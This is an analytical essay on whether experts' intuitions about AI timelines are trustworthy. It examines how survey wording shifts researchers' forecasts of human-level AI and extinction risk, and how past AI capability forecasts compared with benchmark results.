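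The effect may also depend on the kind of knowledge an expert has. *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017) presents a scheme by Dijkstra and colleagues that separates knowledge people can put into words from knowledge they have only through experience. Under this scheme, having to explain a judgment should hurt people who have plenty of experience but can't easily describe what they know, such as students who have seen a lot of art without studying it. It should help people who know the theory well but have little practice, such as new doctors. It should make no difference for people who have a lot of both kinds of knowledge or very little of either.

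This could explain why self-described basketball experts made worse picks when asked to explain them, if they had watched many games without learning to analyse them. But the study did not measure the two kinds of knowledge separately. Without such measurements, one can make almost any result fit by deciding afterwards which kind of expert the participants were.

### An experiment that found neither effect

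In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen made their predictions in advance. Participants estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from pictures showing the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They practised on 250 trials and learned the correct answer after each one. On 20 randomly chosen practice trials, some participants had to justify their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

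In the first experiment, with 144 people, the four features combined by multiplication. People usually handle this kind of task by remembering similar bugs, so the researchers expected justification to push them towards explicit rules and make them less accurate. In the second, with 110 people, the features combined by addition, so explicit rules worked well and justification should have helped.

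Neither prediction came true. People who justified their estimates were about as accurate as those who didn't, and they were no more likely to use rules. When participants later judged new bugs, the first experiment's results were about 6 times more likely if justification had no effect than if it had one, and the second's were 11 times more likely. Another group in the first experiment had to say how much poison each feature contributed, a form of decomposition, but this didn't affect accuracy either. Justifying estimates made people slightly less confident, but only on the trials that required it.

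This is good evidence against a simple rule that reasons help with some tasks and hurt with others. But it doesn't directly test McMackin and Slovic's result, which concerned people who think about reasons before deciding, because here the participants explained their estimates after making them. The participants also gave only 20 justifications, many of them superficial, and got feedback 250 times. Perhaps they learned so much from the correct answers that occasional explanations made no difference.

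### Four questions for an AI researcher

Kahneman and Klein don't discuss AI researchers, but their conditions suggest which of a researcher's hunches are most likely to be worth something.

If AI researchers have expert intuition about anything on this list, it is probably about whether an experiment will work next week. Someone who runs one experiment a week for 20 years sees about 1,000 results, most of them soon after making a guess. This feedback is still incomplete, because a bug can make a run fail even when the idea was good, and researchers never find out whether the ideas they dismissed without trying would have worked.

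A researcher who predicts a benchmark score a year ahead gets only about 20 rounds of feedback in 20 years. They can follow several benchmarks at once, but one new model may raise all the scores together, so the lessons aren't separate. Research methods also change over that time, and habits learned early in a career may later mislead. The feedback is at least clear if the researcher wrote down a prediction to compare with the score.

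The arrival of human-level AI may be partly predictable, since the steady growth of computing power suggests that the subject is less erratic than share prices. But researchers can't learn to forecast it from repeated experience, because they will see it happen at most once. They are like a fire crew at its first skyscraper fire, which may follow regular laws that the crew has never seen at work. Checking a forecast's assumptions along the way, as people did with Bio Anchors, helps only a little.

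Forecasts of catastrophe get the worst feedback. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date and another gives 1%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to learn from it. If the date passes safely, that barely helps anyone choose between the two forecasts, because they gave that outcome a 90% and a 99% chance.

A prediction can also change the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so infected them with the disease he had predicted. A warning about AI could instead help prevent the harm it predicts. If people take precautions because of a high estimate, the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the estimate was too high.

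The same researcher may answer all four questions with similar confidence. Kahneman and Klein call this problem fractionated expertise, meaning that professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and little at others that look closely related. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. A researcher who is often right about next week's experiments has reason for some confidence in those predictions, but can't tell from how a hunch feels that this confidence isn't justified for forecasts about 2040.

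### What poor feedback means for the stated number

These conditions weaken one reason for not stating a timeline. Yudkowsky feared that his probabilities would be worse than the intuitions behind them, but no one has had the kind of training in predicting the date of human-level AI that made the nurses' hunches reliable. An intuition about the date may still be right, and it may contain good reasoning that is hard to put into words, but readers can't assume that it reflects expertise in timing.

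A researcher who turns an untrained hunch into "35% by 2035" has made the hunch clearer without adding any evidence, so the number isn't necessarily a better forecast.

One objection is that formal methods tend to beat experts when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Statistical or other mechanical rules predicted better than professionals in 63 of them and worse in 8, with no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this advantage to consistency, since a rule gives weak evidence the same weight every time.

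But a percentage an expert gives in a survey isn't that kind of rule. A reliable rule needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, similar past cases, and fairly stable conditions. Human-level AI has no past cases, and people disagree about what would count as its arrival. A model such as Bio Anchors does apply its assumptions consistently, but nobody could calibrate its most important inputs against earlier arrivals.

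Dijkstra's scheme gives slightly more support for asking experts for reasons. AI researchers know a lot of theory but have no experience of human-level AI arriving, so explaining a timeline should help them, or make no difference if their theory has little to do with timing. In Hogarth's table, predicting next week's experiment probably belongs where intuition is nearly unbiased and analysis is very hard, which favours the hunch. Next year's benchmark score may be easy to analyse by extending a trend, which favours the calculation. Predicting the arrival of human-level AI seems to combine a possibly large bias in intuition with very hard analysis, and Hogarth makes no prediction for that combination. His example of it is a person making a complicated investment in an area where they have no experience.

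## How far AI researchers' numbers change with the wording of the question

If AI researchers have had no chance to train an intuition about when human-level AI will arrive, they may not have a settled probability in mind. A researcher who answers "30%" could be reporting a belief they already held, or forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A survey can test this by putting the same question in two forms to two randomly chosen groups. If researchers already hold a belief, the two groups should give roughly the same answers.

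The best data come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round is the survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace and colleagues report. Katja Grace ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 forecasts are out of date, but the survey is still a good test of how much wording matters.

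### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents got fixed-years questions and half got fixed-probabilities questions, and each person kept the same format throughout. Some answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Adamczewski reports the medians of the raw answers, before any curve fitting.

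| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The two question formats gave inconsistent forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30% and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The dates for a 10% chance also differed by a factor of two, at 5 and 10 years. Because the survey assigned the formats at random, the gap must come mostly from the question rather than from differences between the people.

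The FAOL answers look worse at first, with a 50% date 70 years away and only a 10% chance within 50 years. But one person could consistently believe both, by expecting a lot to happen between years 50 and 70. The conflict appears only when you add the 10% date of 40 years. A straight line from 10% at 40 years to 50% at 70 years passes through about 23% at 50 years, more than double what the fixed-years group said. (This is only a rough comparison, since the medians come from different people.)

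Fixed-years questions produced later forecasts in all three rounds of the survey, and they also did so for more familiar milestones. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that retail salespeople would be automated within 20 years, the median answer was 50%. But when they asked for the date by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents chose one within 20 years.

The reason for this isn't clear, but the numbers in the question may act as anchors, as they did in O'Hagan's census exercise. People shown 10, 20 and 40 years might spread their probability over that whole range, while those shown 10%, 50% and 90% might look for three dates that feel sensibly spaced.

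### Every task or every occupation

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" matters even more than the choice of format. If an occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL would then arrive no later than HLMI, and for any year *t*

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

The researchers instead expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) well before full automation of labor (FAOL). Their median chance of reaching each within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Combining answers from both question formats, Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who explained how they understood them as they answered, so careless drafting doesn't seem to be the cause.

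Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not much. Even if a disruption would rule out automation completely, a researcher would need to think one about 93% likely within 20 years to go from a 30% chance to a 2% chance.

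The other difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before answering the FAOL question, they had to estimate when surgeons and other particular jobs would be automated, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last automated and estimate a date for it. This may have pushed their answers later, but full automation does depend on the job that is hardest to automate. People answering the HLMI question about "every task" could easily have pictured ordinary tasks and forgotten the hardest ones. So we can't assume that this shorter question got the more natural or more accurate answer.

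A respondent might also reject the premise that a job is just its tasks. That is reasonable, but it seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap, since both definitions are about what machines could do and explicitly exclude adoption.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a third estimate, with a median of 19 years. This is close to the 24 years in the combined HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But each person's answer covers only one research area, and the estimate ignores any acceleration, so we can't use it to decide which of the two direct answers to believe.

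### Turning the answers into one curve

The figure "50% by 2047" also depends on analysts' choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.

Averaging the years instead would hardly have worked. Adamczewski reports that a few people typed enormous numbers, perhaps to say "never", which raised the mean answer for the 50% FAOL date to about 784,000 years. Even for HLMI, the mean was 1,310 years, compared with a median of 20.

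Averaging probabilities has nearly the opposite fault, because the result barely reflects how extreme an answer is. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of experts gives 1% and 10%, and another 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower estimate is ten times smaller in the second pair. An alternative is to convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and take their geometric mean, which gives about 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. But this fails on the survey data, because a single 0% makes the result zero and many respondents typed 0% or 100%.

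Adamczewski uses the median instead, with "very low" confidence that it's an improvement. When opinion is polarised, as it is for FAOL, the median can change sharply if a few people change their minds. For 2080 and 2100, the researchers' fitted curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If 55 people out of 100 say 100% and 45 say 0%, the average is 55% and the median is 100%. If ten of the 55 switch to 0%, the average drops to 45% and the median to 0%.

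Adamczewski also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighting the two questions equally. The merged forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. That 80% date is earlier than the date for either question under the previous averaging method, which was 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. Averaging the two questions' probabilities could not produce a date earlier than both, so the earlier date comes from switching to the median, which ignores how far the most doubtful researchers are from everyone else.

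The practical reason for merging the two forecasts is that readers tend to remember one date, and writers seem to choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the earlier forecast, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and none gave only the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL).

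The merged date of 2073 is 26 years later than the published HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the FAOL date. It is a sensible compromise if researchers have one underlying belief that each question distorts in a different direction. Otherwise, it is just an average of their responses to two different questions. Even after merging, the middle half of researchers gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048.

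### A survey in which the format mattered less

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) used both formats in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view.

Researchers asked for probabilities at fixed years gave medians of 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those asked for the years matching fixed probabilities put the 10% date at 2030, the 50% date at 2050 and the 90% date at 2100. The fixed-years group therefore gave a lower probability for 2100 (70% versus 90%) but a higher one for 2034 (25% versus about 18%, using a straight line between the other group's 2030 and 2050 answers). Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves and found no significant difference between the two formats' 50% dates (p = 0.88).

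Part of the disagreement about 2100 may arise because people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates couldn't answer "never". Someone who thinks there's a 30% chance that AI will never have subjective experience can't give a date by which it's 90% likely, because their probability never rises above 70%. On average, the researchers put the chance of "never" at about 29%. Many of them would have had to invent a date, and Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this made the dates too early.

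The similar 50% dates are evidence against treating framing effects as a simple measure of how little people have thought. One might expect the format to matter most for questions about consciousness, because most AI researchers don't study it, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that limited reflection may make the answers unstable. But stable answers aren't necessarily informed. The public gave the same 10% and 50% dates as the researchers, 2030 and 2050, which are round years that someone with no particular view could easily pick.

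### 5%, or 1 in 15 million

The largest recorded effect in this area comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events and then filled in the blank in "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports these figures. Grace and colleagues cite the same test but describe the question as being about existential risk from AI.

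The two median estimates of the chance of extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, differ by a factor of 750,000. One of the examples people saw was the chance of being killed by lightning, 1 in 300,000. The higher median is 15,000 times that chance, and the lower one is one-fiftieth of it.

The respondents were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers or practised forecasters. Grace and colleagues think researchers' mathematical training may partly protect them from this effect, which is plausible. But the effect is so large that even a much weaker version would matter. If researchers' answers moved by half as many orders of magnitude, 5% would still become about 1 in 17,000.

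The test also changed two things at once. The "1 in X" group filled in a different blank and saw a set of tiny probabilities, so the result doesn't show which change caused the difference. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections and rain, and "1 in a million" used for lotteries. Perhaps many respondents just wanted to say "very unlikely, but possible" and picked a number that sounded like that in the format they were given.

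This matters for the AI survey because 5% was also the researchers' median probability for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI. AI Impacts argues that the researchers didn't mean a tiny probability. Someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it's unlikely that all of them meant tiny probabilities too. AI Impacts would also expect researchers who had thought more about advanced AI to give lower probabilities if the "1 in X" answers were people's considered views, but those researchers give similar or somewhat higher ones.

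The first argument is good evidence against typing errors but weaker evidence against anchoring, because someone who sees a percentage scale may never consider a probability as low as 0.0001%. The comparison with people who had thought more about AI is better evidence, though people who worry about AI are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This shows, as AI Impacts says, that worried researchers aren't driving the result. But we would also expect the same median if 5% were a natural way to write "small, but I wouldn't rule it out".

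Small changes of wording within the percentage format had much less effect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists three versions of the extinction question, with medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. These differ by only one step between popular round numbers, but they are inconsistent. The 10% is for extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the general version, which had a median of 5%.

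People usually treat very small probabilities as zero but overestimate them once asked to think about the event, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a Forecasting Research Institute post about following up its tournament on existential risk. A survey on extinction has to ask people to think about extinction, so it may lead them to overestimate the risk.

### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

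Sometimes the wording leaves it unclear what a number refers to. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23% of panelists, but the institute's report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario.

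Bouchard objected in November 2025 that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote might think the candidate is 90% likely to win. The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in the post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*.

Let *p* be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose they expect a share *a* of the panel to vote "rapid" if it is, and a share *b* to do so if it isn't. The share they should expect is

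*S* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

With *p* at 23%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the expected share is about 36%. That is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which the institute uses. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. So an expert could correctly write 23%, 36% or 20% with the same beliefs, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

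The reverse calculation doesn't work either, because nobody asked the panel for *a* and *b*. An answer of 23% implies a *p* of about 4% with those values of *a* and *b*, but about 28% if the expert expects shares of 70% and 5%.

Most respondents probably didn't do this algebra. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and titotal mentions one superforecaster who admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which is what the report's readers wanted to know. The original description would then happen to be right, but only for those people.

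The institute asked the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but it can count panelists' votes and use them to score the forecasts and reward accuracy. By 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one question doesn't undermine the rest.

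Bouchard also complained about anchoring. Even in the slow scenario, AI did about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes, yet respondents had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply shows how differently people read the descriptions, but testing whether the scenarios shifted the answers would require a second version of the question with a less ambitious slow scenario.

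### A distorted belief, or none to distort

One reading of these results is that researchers do have beliefs about AI timelines, but the question format changes the numbers they give. Between 2022 and 2023, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. The fixed-years format gave the later of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, at 34 years, but even that was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. This suggests that answers in both formats reflected something researchers had learned.

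That explanation is weaker over a longer period. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. It's hard to think of a single change in beliefs about human-level AI that would move the two dates in opposite directions.

Alternatively, most researchers may have no number in mind until someone asks for one. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might say expert opinion on this is "undefined or unstable" rather than that experts disagree.

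We would expect a consistent bias, with fixed years producing later dates round after round, under either reading. Under the second, people who build an answer from the same materials will tend to build it in the same way. A better test would be whether the format matters less to the 7.6%. Anyone could check this with the survey's public anonymised data, although splitting such a small group by format and question would leave few people in each part.

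The answer is most likely somewhere between the two and differs by question. Many researchers may believe HLMI is something like "a few decades, possibly sooner" away, which fits both 17 and 34 years, the 50% dates for the two formats after curve fitting. The format then affects which point in that range they report. But no such range easily includes both a 30% and a 2% chance within 20 years for two events that should nearly coincide, so at least some researchers can't have had a worked-out belief about those events for the question to distort.

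This partly supports Yudkowsky's worry that a stated number can be worse than the intuition behind it. If a researcher's real view is "a few decades", any extra precision in their survey answer comes from the questionnaire. But the HLMI and FAOL answers conflicted before anyone fitted a curve to them, and the conflict isn't specific to numbers. The word "occupations" brings different things to mind than "tasks" does, and it would do so even if researchers answered in words.

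If Grace and colleagues had offered only the answers "likely" and "unlikely", most researchers would presumably have called both HLMI (30%) and FAOL (2%) unlikely within 20 years. The two results would have looked consistent, although one probability was 15 times the other. Similarly, "very unlikely, but possible" could mean 5% or 1 in 15 million. Respondents answering in words would have been just as unsure and just as easily led by the question. Asking for numbers in several formats at least reveals the instability, and the LEAP report could be corrected only because it had printed a figure that critics could compare with the question.

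## How accurate stated forecasts about AI have been

People can check a numerical forecast against events even if the questionnaire partly shaped the number. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of settled AI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but several batches have come due since mid-2025. Most of those about what AI systems can do turned out too low.

### A tournament from 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. There were 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

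Four of those were about AI systems' results on tests and in a contest. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
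| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as a yes-or-no question, the olympiad gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. So participants didn't underestimate technology in general, and the superforecasters' caution, which made them less accurate on AI, helped them just as much on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

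Stated probabilities also let us measure how strongly the AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters. The experts' probability for the olympiad outcome was about 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But rapid progress in language models drove all four, so together they are much weaker evidence than a ratio of 65.

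Individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. It would have been useless for the AI tests, where scores rose quickly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was probably enough to beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

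### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey, by the website AI Digest, drew a very different group, 421 people recruited mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They also predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Level when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
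|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
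| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, the forecasts were about right, apart from a large miss on Cybench. The FrontierMath forecast was very close, but most forecasters had to predict a smaller rise than the starting score of 2% suggests. About two thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record to 24%. Some people gave numbers without much thought. For example, a few predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest that Epoch thinks is possible.

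The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. It put the companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 at $4.7 billion, when it was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

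AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

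### A Millennium Prize problem

In August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its LEAP panel, which included 277 experts, how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by each of three dates (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems, all then unsolved, in 2000 and offered a prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time the survey began.

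| By | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

A quarter of the experts therefore thought AI was unlikely even to help much with one of these problems in the next 15 years.

The survey closed on 15 September 2025. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it within 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November and was also found with AI.

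If the September proof settles the question for all three dates, the median forecasts score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. An expert who gave 30% for 2040 scores 0.49 on that date and would have done better by answering 50%. One event can't show that 10% was a bad forecast, because events given a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. But a straight line between the panel's answers for 2030 and 2040 gives roughly even odds by about 2037, and the proof came more than ten years earlier.

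AI researchers surveyed a little earlier were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) cites the now-published results of the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey. The median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

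Many of the panelists with low forecasts had reasoned from past frequency, pointing out that only one of the seven problems had fallen in 25 years. If problems fall at random at that rate, the chance that at least one falls within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*T*/25)

Counting from September 2025, this base rate gives a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. It covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The median expert gave almost the same chances for the two earlier dates, 10% and 20%, as if AI would hardly change the pace of mathematics before 2030. The experts may not have calculated the base rate, and those with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates or said that AI made them irrelevant. Checking past frequencies was probably the most useful habit that forecasters learned in the geopolitical tournaments, but here it held people back because they were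 forecasting a change in the rate.

Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a remark that others dismissed as corporate talk. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. AI solved it only a couple of months after that period ended, though another company solved it first.

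Some of the low forecasts may also reflect the prize's waiting period rather than doubts about AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many panelists thought this ruled out 2027 and made 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. A wait that began in September 2026 would last until at least September 2028. If LEAP waits for the prize before resolving the question, an expert who gave 3% for 2027 could score very well without having foreseen the proof. Readers can tell from the written reasons whether a forecast was low because of the waiting period or because of doubts about AI, at least for panelists who mentioned the rule.

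### Scores that overtook the panel

LEAP's benchmark forecasts don't have this problem, and they were also too low. In 2025 the median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90% by then. Todd puts the score at 94% in September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three different ones between them. On a test that small, the difference between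 14% and 33% is about three problems, so the miss sounds worse than it was.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how it estimates time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

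When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

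They also reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but these were for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for 80% success. The shape of METR's curve allows a rough conversion. Success at 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time a task gets twice as long, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or just under 7 hours. If the odds fall more slowly, it might be an eighth, or about 3.4 hours, which matches the panel's forecast.

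The other evidence suggests that the forecasts were too low. Todd had forecast an 80% horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, and in late October he thought this was on track. The same panel gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from six hours to eight in about six weeks.

Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is a useful contrast because she gave a range. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the March estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close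 to her original median, so she may have given up on a good forecast too early, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

### Nobody left out the numbers

These forecasts can be scored, averaged and traced to particular mistakes because people wrote down numbers. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the coming year and later grades them, but it doesn't give probabilities. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, which comes to 57% with half credit for the partial ones. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the writers were. They were well calibrated if they thought each prediction was slightly more likely than not, but badly overconfident if they felt 90% sure.

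But none of these exercises show whether giving numbers made anyone's judgment better or worse, because everyone gave numbers, as in the Good Judgment Project, and there was no group to compare them with. The panel's forecasts were low, but giving numbers could have helped, hurt or made no difference. LEAP could test this by asking a random half of its members for probabilities, then asking all of them which of two milestones will come first. Members can answer that question without giving a percentage, and events would show which half chose better.

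The AI Digest forecasters were about right on most benchmarks for 2025, while the forecasts from LEAP's experts were far too low on similar tests for 2026 and 2030. Both groups answered in numbers, so giving a number can't explain why one did better. The AI Digest forecasters expected faster progress in general, and they had an easier task because they were mostly forecasting only a year ahead.

Heads of AI companies are the closest thing to a comparison group that doesn't give probabilities, since they tend to just name dates in interviews. Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well, and better than the panels. This is limited evidence for plain hunches over elicited probabilities, because company heads see models before the public does and have some power to make their own predictions come true.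 They also have a financial interest in sounding optimistic, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate over these 18 months.

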